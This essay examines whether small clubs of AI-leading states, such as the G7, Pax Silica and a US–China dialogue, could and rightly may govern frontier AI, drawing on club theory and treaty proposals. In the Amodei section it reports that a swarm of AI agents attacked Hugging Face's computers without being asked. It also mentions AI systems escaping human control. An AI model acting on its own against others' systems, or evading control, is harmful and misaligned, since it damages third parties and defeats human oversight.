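# Small groups of AI-leading states and their claim to act for humanity

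## The groupings, their members and the terms used

A few states host most of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and another small, partly overlapping set hosts the firms that make the chips those systems run on. The technology affects people everywhere, including in countries that have neither. Some of the leading states coordinate their AI policies in small groups, such as the G7, a forum of seven large industrial democracies, and Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on chip supply. Several writers have proposed groups with much stronger powers. People disagree about whether such groups would work and whether a handful of governments has the right to decide these matters for everyone else.

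### Where the computing power is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the set changes as developers release new models. Developers produce these systems in training runs, long computations that adjust a system's internal numbers until its outputs fit a very large body of data. Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run.

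The dataset behind Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) covers systems trained with at least 10²³ FLOP, which corresponds to training costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, one H100 would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to do that much arithmetic, and a thousand would need about 28 hours. Frontier models take far more than 10²³ FLOP, so their developers need data centres with tens of thousands of chips, which only some countries have.

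The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, an expert body, in 2025. The panel cited estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries, as UN News (2026) reported in July. According to the panel, companies from the same two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. The shares of computing power may have changed since they were measured, as world AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

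Other counts differ mostly because they measure different things. The World Bank found that high-income countries held 97% of the capacity of the top 500 high-performance computing systems in June 2025. That would leave 3% for all other countries, including China, while the panel puts China alone at 15%. Both figures can be right only if they cover different machines, and the World Bank's is for high-performance computing in general while the panel's is for AI supercomputers. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China, but warns that such counts ignore size and computing capacity.

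Stanford HAI attributes 50 of the notable AI models released in 2025 to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea, and one each to Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", because the curators also include models for historical importance or high citation rates, so frontier models are probably more concentrated than these figures suggest.

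Companies, not governments, own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. People who speak of a state "having" compute usually mean that it can pass laws binding the owners.

The usual count of countries with AI data centres is 32, a figure from University of Oxford researchers that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, repeated in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The researchers looked at nine cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives their tally as 225 cloud regions, meaning clusters of large connected data centres, of which 132 had chips for AI. Keegan (2025), in *Just 32 countries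 have an AI data center*, pointed out that the census covered publicly available data centres, so it would miss a cluster that a government or a company keeps for its own use. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a chart from the same Oxford work, shows 33 countries, only 24 of which have compute suited to training advanced models. The figure of 32 is best read as a rough count, now more than a year old, of the countries where a customer can rent AI chips.

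A state may also host data centres that it does not control. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that building data centres locally does not guarantee digital sovereignty if foreign entities run them.

### The chokepoints in chip production

A chokepoint is a step in the chip supply chain that only one or a few firms or states can perform. Four of these steps come up repeatedly in proposals to govern AI through its hardware.

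- **Design.** American firms dominate. Stanford HAI credits Nvidia's chips with over 60% of world AI compute and those of Google and Amazon with much of the rest. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, has a small share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* carries an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.
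- **Lithography machines.** These print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that chipmakers use for the most advanced chips.
- **Fabrication.** TSMC, in Taiwan, makes virtually every leading AI chip, including those that Nvidia and its American rival AMD design. A TSMC expansion in the United States began operating in 2025, but Stanford HAI still describes the company as a single point of dependency for the whole industry.
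- **Memory.** AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which moves large volumes of data in and out quickly. The leading makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

No state on this list could make a frontier chip on its own. China, second in the world in compute and in models, leads none of the four steps. The membership of "a club of the leading states" therefore depends on the criterion. It would be the United States and China if the criterion is frontier laboratories, but the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea if it is control of chokepoints. Those four states would be most likely to use the chokepoints against China.

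### What counts as a club

A minilateral club (or "club") is a group of a few states that set rules or coordinate policy among themselves and decide who may join. An outsider state is one that is affected by a club's decisions but has no vote in them.

Political scientists usually define such groups by contrast with multilateralism. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from John Ruggie's classic definition, in which three or more states coordinate their relations according to general principles of proper conduct for a whole class of actions. Many clubs would qualify by that definition alone, since seven states can adopt a general principle as easily as 190 can. Natorski also cites Vincent Pouliot, who distinguishes multilateral dialogue from minilateralism, bilateralism and coalitions of the willing because it is inclusive and does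 not discriminate.

Groupings are better classified by how they admit members than by their size. A bilateral deal has two parties and normally no procedure for adding a third. In a club, the existing members can refuse new ones, so even a group of thirty governments is a club if it picks its members. A treaty open to all may have only a dozen parties in its first year, but any state can join on the terms in the text, as under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Joining an existing treaty or club is called accession.

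A universal body is an institution that every state may join by right, and the standard example is the United Nations. *Towards a Johannesburg declaration on AI governance* (Alden and Chan, 2025) classes the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states, as "universal governance", and the G7's work on AI as "club governance". The Secretary-General described the Global Dialogue as having "every nation at the same table", according to a UN transcript.

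Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, is not a UN member. Admission requires a recommendation from the Security Council, where China has a veto.

### Clubs that write voluntary rules

Of the existing groupings, some write voluntary rules, one secures supply, and one is a channel between rivals.

The G7 Hiroshima AI Process began in May 2023, when Japan chaired the G7. The members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The process's main product is a voluntary code of conduct for developers. China, Taiwan and South Korea are not members, and the Netherlands is represented only through the EU.

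The AI safety summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, attended by the EU and 28 states, including the United States and China. Further summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and India in 2026. The Indian meeting, the AI Impact Summit, ran from 16 to 20 February, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the scientific report of the same name. The summits have no fixed membership. The host government decides whom to invite, so they count as clubs, though they include many more states than the G7. The states at Bletchley also commissioned the series to which the scientific report belongs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on an advisory panel with nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies.

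The Seoul summit led to a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which had attended the Bletchley summit a year earlier, was not a founding member.

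### A club that secures supply

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to finished chips. Reports differ on which states signed the founding declaration with the United States. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) names Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. KBS World's *Pax Silica*, from South Korea's public broadcaster, adds the United Kingdom and reports that the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands attended without signing.

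In November 2026 ten participants signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), a reprint of the US State Department's announcement, lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The full membership may be larger, but the Netherlands and Taiwan, home to the leading lithography and fabrication firms, are neither among the founding signatories nor among these ten. Without them, a chip coalition has leverage over design and memory, but over lithography and fabrication only as far as its members can influence the Dutch and Taiwanese governments.

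### Talks between rivals

In late September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. The United States calls the arrangement the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

A deal between the United States and China is bilateral by the test of admission, but it belongs beside the clubs because a rule that both countries enforced would cover most of frontier AI without any other government's agreement. By the panel's estimate they have about 90% of the computing power, and they also have nearly all the leading models. Neither the G7 nor Pax Silica could adopt such a rule, because China belongs to neither. Both countries attended the safety summit at Bletchley, but the summits produce only voluntary rules.

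### "Super intelligence" in American documents

The dialogue's name can mislead, because the US government now uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that President Donald Trump proposed replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in his address to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. A week later he signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to make the change in official communications. Section 3 of the order, which appears in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term as whatever "artificial intelligence" already covers in US law, which arguably includes spam filters. The definition may not last, because the order also requires the President's science and technology adviser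 to send him draft legislation for a new one within 60 days.

Researchers have long used the word, generally written "superintelligence", in a much narrower sense, to mean AI far more capable than humans. The marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dubé, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*, thought this clash of meanings was a major reason the rebranding would not catch on. China has not adopted the new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, its foreign ministry went on writing "artificial intelligence" and added that it "respects the US side's wording". The "super intelligence supply chains" in the San Francisco Declaration are therefore the chips, data centres and power plants of ordinary present-day AI. The US–China dialogue is likewise not a negotiation about superintelligence in the researchers' sense, although that subject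 could come up.

### Two separate questions

People arguing about clubs often confuse whether a club could control advanced AI with whether it is entitled to do so on behalf of everyone else. The first question is about power, meaning whether the members could detect and stop a dangerous training run, even in a country outside the club. The second is about legitimacy, the right to make rules that others have reason to respect. One possible source of that right is authorisation, in which those on whose behalf someone acts give consent that makes the action theirs as well.

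Suppose the states that hold the four chokepoints agreed to sell no chips to anyone who trains a model above a set number of FLOP. If the embargo worked, developers in Brazil and Nigeria would have to live with a limit on which their countries had no vote. The embargo might therefore pass the test of control but fail the test of legitimacy. If the UN General Assembly adopted the same limit by a large majority, Brazil and Nigeria would have had a vote, and the Assembly would have a far better claim to speak for the world. But it could not enforce the limit, because its resolutions on such matters do not bind states and the UN has no chips to withhold.

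## The case for a small group of states that hold the chips and the laboratories

Supporters of a club start from the imbalance in that example, where the states with the chips could stop a training run and the General Assembly could not. Few of them claim that a small group is fairer than a large one. They would make their argument in four steps.

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years, which is less time than the world's governments usually need to agree on a treaty.
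2. Only a few states host the leading laboratories and the chip firms, so only those few can cause the catastrophe or prevent it.
3. Agreement gets harder with every extra party.
4. The few should therefore agree among themselves first and open the deal to others afterwards.

The argument also needs the moral premise that an undemocratic deal on a grave problem is better than no deal. In a discussion of climate talks, Carnegie Council (2013), an ethics organisation in New York, said supporters of small groups accept some loss of fairness for this reason. That loss is worth accepting only if the small group would deliver the deal.

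### The danger and the states behind it

Dario Amodei, head of the American frontier AI company Anthropic, made one of the best-known recent cases for urgency in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. First, AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which he thinks has sharply accelerated progress since the summer. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks governments are too slow for this, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the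 Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

Amodei has a commercial interest in some of his proposals, which would hold back Chinese developers that compete with his company. But people with less at stake commercially are also alarmed. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped to invent the methods behind today's AI, put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). These are personal judgements, and other experts find them far too high. Urgency is a reason to choose whichever arrangement could take effect soonest, which is a club only if its members can agree.

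The evidence for concentration is firmer. The UN panel estimates that the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers. O'Keefe (2024) wrote in *Chips for Peace* that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe account for more than 90% of the total value of the chip supply chain. Even Adan, an advocate of wider participation, accepted in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* that responsible policies in the few leading developer countries might be enough for now to remove much of the global risk.

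But the second step of the argument conflates the states that host the frontier laboratories, which could cause a catastrophe, with the states that hold the chokepoints, which could prevent one by withholding chips or the machines that make them. China hosts frontier laboratories but does not hold a chokepoint.

### Why small groups find it easier to agree

The economist Mancur Olson made the classic argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups tend to provide too little of a public good unless somebody rewards those who contribute or punishes those who don't. A public good is one that everybody enjoys whether or not they helped to pay for it, such as clean air or the absence of a catastrophe. Suppose one costs 10 to provide and is worth 100 in total. If five members share the benefit equally, each gets 20, so any one of them would gain by paying the whole bill alone.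 If fifty share it, each gets 2, so each waits for somebody else to pay.

Olson's account depends on how much each member stands to gain, which a state's share of the world's computing power does not measure. The United States has about 75% of the computing power but only about 4% of the world's people. If AI mostly causes harm abroad, American voters have little reason to support restraint. The case is much stronger if the danger is extinction. On Hinton's lower figure of 10%, the expected loss for the United States alone is about 34 million lives, and a government that believed the figure would have reason to make large sacrifices even if no other country contributed.

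Negotiation is a separate difficulty, and one rough measure of it is the number of pairs of parties that might have something to settle. Among n parties there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The seven states of the G7 make 21 pairs and the 193 members of the United Nations make 18,528, so the UN has about 28 times as many states as the G7 but about 882 times as many pairs.

The number of pairs overstates the difficulty, because states in a large negotiation form blocs and react to a common draft. In 1994, 123 countries, which made 7,503 pairs, agreed on the rules of the World Trade Organization. Unanimity is probably the more serious obstacle. If, for illustration, each state had a 95% chance of accepting a given text, independently of the others, seven states would all accept about 70% of the time, and 193 states about once in 20,000 attempts. A treaty can enter into force without the states that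 refuse it, but some states' refusals matter more than others.

The political economist Miles Kahler coined the word "minilateralism" in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021), and the journalist Moisés Naím made it popular. In *Minilateralism*, a 2009 essay for the magazine *Foreign Policy*, Naím proposed inviting a "magic number" of countries, the smallest number that could have the largest possible effect on a given problem. This is muddled if taken literally, since the largest effect would usually need every country, but his examples show what he meant. He chose the G20 for trade, with 85% of the world economy, the 20 largest polluters for climate, with 75% of greenhouse gas emissions, and 21 countries for nuclear proliferation. He expected countries left out to call this undemocratic, and he wanted every such deal to be open to any country willing to follow its rules.

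Naím argued that big negotiations had produced almost nothing for more than a decade. That now looks too pessimistic, because nearly every state adopted the Paris Agreement on climate in 2015. But its obligations are weak, since each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009), an early reply on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argued instead that Naím and his critics had almost entirely ignored norms and legality.

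If computing power is the right measure, two countries already account for a larger share of frontier AI than Naím considered sufficient, so his magic number for AI might be as low as two.

### Nordhaus's club and its penalty

A small group can agree and still achieve very little. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus explains why this happens with carbon emissions and what might change it.

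In the simplest version of Nordhaus's model, countries differ only in size. A country that acts alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output multiplied by the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, because it ignores the damage that falls on others. If there are ten equal countries and each ton does $25 of damage, each country charges $2.50. If two of them make a pact and count each other's losses, they raise their price to $5, still only a fifth of the efficient level. Adding members raises the agreed price further, but it also raises what each member would save by leaving while the others stay in. Nordhaus found that the only stable groups here have two or three members. He called the tendency of climate coalitions to end up either small or shallow the "small coalition paradox".

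His remedy was a club whose members commit to a minimum carbon price at home and penalise non-members with a uniform tariff on all imports from them. To test the idea, he divided the world into 15 regions and combined four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%. For each of the 44 combinations, he used a computer to search for a stable coalition, in which no region or set of regions could gain by switching sides.

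Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four prices. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 3% or more captured all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a tariff of 5% captured nearly all of them. At $100 the scheme mostly failed, because cutting emissions cost so much that most regions preferred to pay the tariff.

His figures for the United States show how the penalty works. With a carbon price of $25 and no tariff, the country is $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club. With a 4% tariff and all other high-income countries already in the club, it is $44.1 billion a year better off as a member. Most of the difference comes from tariffs, which it collects from outsiders if it joins and pays to members if it does not.

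Nordhaus's result supports a club that controls something outsiders want, and chips are an obvious candidate. But the result only partly applies to AI. His club succeeds when nearly everyone joins, so his model doesn't support keeping the group small. His tariffs also raise money for the members that impose them, whereas a chip embargo loses the seller a customer, unless another buyer takes the chips at the same price. Nordhaus warned that most sanctions hurt the countries that impose them. He also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, which he hoped to ensure by amending trade law. China could retaliate, because it refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals with many uses in electronics, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

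### When a state would join an AI club

Nordhaus's reasoning gives a simple condition for AI. A state joins if the cost of complying is less than the value of access to the club's chips and models plus its own share of the reduced risk:

C < A + R

Here C is the cost of complying, A is the value of access, and R is how much this state's joining reduces its own risk. R excludes any safety the club would provide even if the state stayed out.

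In an invented example, complying would cost a middle-sized state $10 billion a year in lost business and data-centre inspections. Access to the club's chips and models would be worth $12 billion a year to it. Its joining would also reduce the world's expected losses by $40 billion a year, and the state's own share of that benefit would be 5%, or $2 billion. The state would therefore join, for a net gain of $4 billion a year. If the club offered no access, the state would get only the $2 billion benefit for its $10 billion, so it would stay out and free-ride in the ordinary sense, even though the world would gain $40 billion if it joined.

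Now suppose a rival supplier offers the state chips and models with no compliance requirements. If that offer is worth B, the state loses only A − B by staying out, and the condition becomes C < (A − B) + R.

| What the state can get outside the club | Access lost by staying out | Own share of reduced risk | Cost of complying | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 2 | 10 | +4 |
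| A rival's offer worth 3 | 9 | 2 | 10 | +1 |
| A rival's offer worth 5 | 7 | 2 | 10 | −1 |
| A rival's offer worth 12 | 0 | 2 | 10 | −8 |

With these figures, the state's choice changes from joining the club to staying out when the rival's offer is worth 4. The rival can therefore keep this state out with chips and models a third as valuable as the club's, provided they come without conditions.

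A rival can supply AI models more easily than chips. Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, so Chinese chips cannot yet replace American ones for many buyers, but a developer can let anyone download a finished model. The political scientist Michael McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, warned that if Chinese firms offer developing countries cheaper AI models and the United States offers no alternative, American lectures about communism will not persuade those countries. Strict controls could also make the rival stronger over time. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes critics who expect such controls to encourage competing technologies that may one day surpass the American ones.

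A state also has to judge whether its access will last. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred non-US nationals from two of Anthropic's most advanced models, then lifted the ban less than three weeks later (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). In the invented example, with no rival in the market, a state would do better to stay out if it saw more than a one-in-three chance of losing access, because the expected value of access would fall below 8.

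A club can respond by sharing more of its technology or by asking less of its members. It can also persuade the rival to attach the same conditions to its own sales, which would reduce B to zero but effectively make the rival a member.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

The AI industry's best-known version of the club excludes the main rival. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei recommended an "entente" of democracies. Its members would secure their supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported the coalition. He expected the coalition to grow until even its worst adversaries were better off accepting the bargain than competing. Like Nordhaus's club, the entente would use exclusion to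 draw others in, but the penalties would include military weakness as well as lost trade.

Amodei continued to support the chip policy as his view of the danger changed. In a January 2026 essay, he argued that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity and that the critical period would probably fall within those years, so there was "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). His company, Anthropic, took the same position in May. It described two scenarios for 2028 and argued that successful safety talks with China were most likely in the one where the United States had defended its lead in compute.

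By September he no longer wanted the democracies to go as fast as they could. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators access like that of employees to check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law was an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance. He said that the steps need not come strictly in that order and that pacing did not mean halting development. He believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

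Amodei did not want China to use that time to catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backed restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stronger protection against the theft of models. If governments and companies carried out these measures well, he expected them to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. In November, Amodei (2026) summed up his third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

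Chinese commentators found this contradictory. Xiang Ligang, a technology analyst, objected that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while explicitly trying to put China further behind. His remarks appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported them in English in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). Both outlets have an interest in promoting the criticism, but it has some merit.

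The two aims are compatible, since a country can negotiate from a position of strength. But if the export controls stay in place whether or not China complies, complying doesn't gain it access. China then has reason to comply only if its own share of the reduced risk outweighs the disadvantages, which would include accepting a lasting second place. Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, predicted that China would refuse any pacing deal on such terms, and recommended that the United States threaten to throttle trade to obtain a mutual one. Such a threat works more like Nordhaus's tariff, because China could avoid the penalty by agreeing.

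China might still accept restraint without getting chips in return if its leaders feared losing control of AI as much as Amodei does. In November 2024 the Chinese and American governments agreed that they should not delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, and the agreement included no chip sales. But they probably gave up little, since neither was known to want to delegate those decisions, and they would both give up much more by limiting frontier training.

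### Which states the argument selects

The four steps select the states whose refusal would defeat the scheme, whether or not they are democracies or allies. Naím applied his own test this way. His 21 countries for nuclear proliferation included all the recognised and de facto nuclear powers, including Russia, China and North Korea as well as the United States. Nordhaus likewise treated China as another region that would join or stay out according to its interests, and in his simulations with a tariff it joined 63% of the time.

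The same test produces an awkward membership for an AI group. If Italy or Canada left the G7's work on AI, the remaining members' power over frontier training would hardly change. If China stayed out of a limit on training, the country with the second-largest stock of compute could ignore it. If the Netherlands or Taiwan stayed out, the group could not be sure of controlling lithography or fabrication. A group that met the test would therefore include both China and Taiwan, although Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and objects to Taiwan taking part in international bodies as a state.

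The Toda Peace Institute makes a related objection to Amodei's coalition of democracies. A weapon designed with the help of a frontier model, or a system that escapes human control, would threaten people inside and outside the coalition. Its members could make their own laboratories safe and still suffer from an accident in a laboratory elsewhere.

The case for leaving China out therefore needs another premise, such as that China cannot reach the frontier without the club's chips. *America First*, an essay on Substack, goes further and starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model. In that case, Naím's number would be one, and the United States could slow down without any other country's agreement.

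That would work only while the American lead lasted. Suppose that the lead is one year, that American developers halve their speed, and that Chinese developers continue at the Americans' former pace. The gap would close by half a year each year and disappear after two. In those two years the Americans would make one year's progress, so they would gain one extra year for safety work. This is about as much time as Amodei hoped for, but it would use up the whole lead. If Chinese developers depend on copying American models, they would slow down as well and the lead would last longer.

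### Whether rivals would comply

Defenders of a democratic club reply that China belongs on the list in theory but would cheat. Each side would rather both slowed down than both raced, but it might prefer even more to race while the other slowed, and it most fears slowing while the other races. Under an agreement that nobody can check, the honest party may therefore end up worse off than with no agreement. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) uses this kind of game theory to explain why a slowdown by one side alone fails, and then turns to methods of verification.

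The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit strategic missiles in 1972 without trusting each other, partly because each could count the other's launchers by satellite. Satellites can also photograph a data centre, but the images do not show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. O'Keefe, who wants the United States and its allies to form the core of a club, conceded that nobody yet knows whether states can monitor and enforce such rules at an acceptable cost.

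If verification turns out to be impossible, a pact with China would do little to restrain it. But leaving China out of the group would not make it comply either, since it would have promised nothing and would admit no inspectors. Excluding China is better only if withholding chips would restrain it more than an imperfectly verified agreement would, or if the agreement would lull the other members into slowing down while China raced ahead. The members could reduce that risk by slowing down only as far as inspections confirmed that China was doing the same.

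Countries other than China also give grounds for distrust. O'Keefe pointed out that any government may be tempted to go easy on its own leading companies for the sake of national security, so a club of allies would need inspections too. Chinese leaders who had read Amodei's forecast of a wider American lead would want proof that American laboratories had slowed down.

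## Three proposed designs for such a group

Several writers have designed a small group as an institution, with members, votes and penalties, and three of the designs are detailed enough to compare. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI. Forethought, a research organisation, has drafted a treaty under which a similar set of countries would build frontier AI together. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, have drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence.

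All three designs try to deal with distrust among the members. Outsider states would have the further problem of depending on the group's promises.

### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe took his title from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the UN General Assembly, which laid the foundation for the current international nuclear rules. Member states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and coordinating, for instance through controls on chip exports, to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. O'Keefe meant the commitments to reinforce each other. The benefits would compensate states for the cost of regulation, and the export controls would make it harder for countries that refused to regulate to build dangerous models.

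The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, because together they can shut others out of the chip supply chain. Most states willing to accept the whole package could join. O'Keefe left open whether members had to be democracies and noted that China had shown some interest in preventing an AI catastrophe.

The common rules would be narrow. Developers would test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, and models without such capabilities would be subject only to ordinary national law. Governments would find the developers by monitoring the companies that rent out the most computing power.

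O'Keefe doubted that states would let an international regulator govern their AI companies directly. Instead, states would negotiate standards, a central organisation would publish them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear safety, and each state would write them into its own law. Inspectors from the organisation would check compliance, members would assess each other, and the most powerful members would also use their intelligence services and diplomacy. A state that failed to comply would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier chips and software. O'Keefe specified no voting rule for the administration to set standards or expel a member, and no date or event that would end the arrangement. He did suggest that the allies agree on procedures to "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states" when they coordinate export controls.

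The benefits would go mainly to members, especially those in the Global South. They might be subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity, help with adapting models to local needs, or cash. A state that stayed out would have no firm claim to any of this, and the members would try to keep it from developing, buying or stealing high-risk models. The plan therefore mainly offers such a state the chance to join.

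O'Keefe also warned against benefits that a state could keep after breaking the agreement, such as chips or a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). That is sensible for non-proliferation, but it pushes the club towards benefits it can withdraw, such as access to a model running in somebody else's data centre, which a country can lose overnight.

### What has become of O'Keefe's premises

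When O'Keefe wrote in July 2024, he could name four leading frontier developers, all American. The American lead has since become less secure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated in the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A club that punishes states by excluding them from the frontier has less to withhold if a rival is only six months behind.

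His premise about hardware has held up better. American and allied firms still lead at every chokepoint, but chips get past the export controls. Scher and colleagues thought that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them, working together at full speed, could perform 10²³ operations in about 17 minutes, although smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers. Such a wide range is also a bad sign for the scheme, because inspectors can't be sure they have checked every chip without knowing how many there are.

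O'Keefe expected allied coordination on exports to become more formal. Pax Silica is a step in that direction, but its purpose is to secure supply, not to make members regulate their own laboratories.

He acknowledged that the plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and their governments regulate them in good faith. Companies still own most of the computing power. But the short-lived American ban on foreigners using two of Anthropic's models gave other governments more reason to doubt American good faith, or at least American consistency. A state that had joined to get access would have lost it without breaking any rule.

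### How Intelsat shared out its votes

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases its design on the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), which built and owned the first global satellite communications network. According to the paper, the United States had the technology and money to build the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962. Within a month, the government had decided to leave the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations because it wanted weighted votes and expected them to insist on one vote per country. Two years later, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements.

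Each member's votes depended on how much it would use the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. It started with 60.1% of the votes. Later members could receive at most 17% between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, but never so far that the American share fell below 50.5%. (These figures don't quite fit together, because 83% of 60.1 is 49.9, so one of them is probably slightly off.)

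The United States held a majority of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so the United States had to win over at least one European country. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan could then supply all the extra votes, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

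In return for favourable terms at the start, the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones later. Talks on these "definitive" agreements opened in February 1969, and a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia led to a text in May 1971, which took effect in February 1973. The new agreements capped the American share at 40%, however much the country used the system, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote. After a transition that lasted until 1979, they also took management away from COMSAT, the private American company that had run the network.

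The United States went from a guaranteed majority to a minority of the votes in under nine years because it had promised to renegotiate. This is an encouraging precedent for getting a dominant state to share power later, but the circumstances helped. American officials expected to lose influence anyway as their technological lead shrank, and they cared most about early decisions, such as which type of satellite to launch. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to make the same bargain if its dominance in AI grows.

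### Intelsat for AGI

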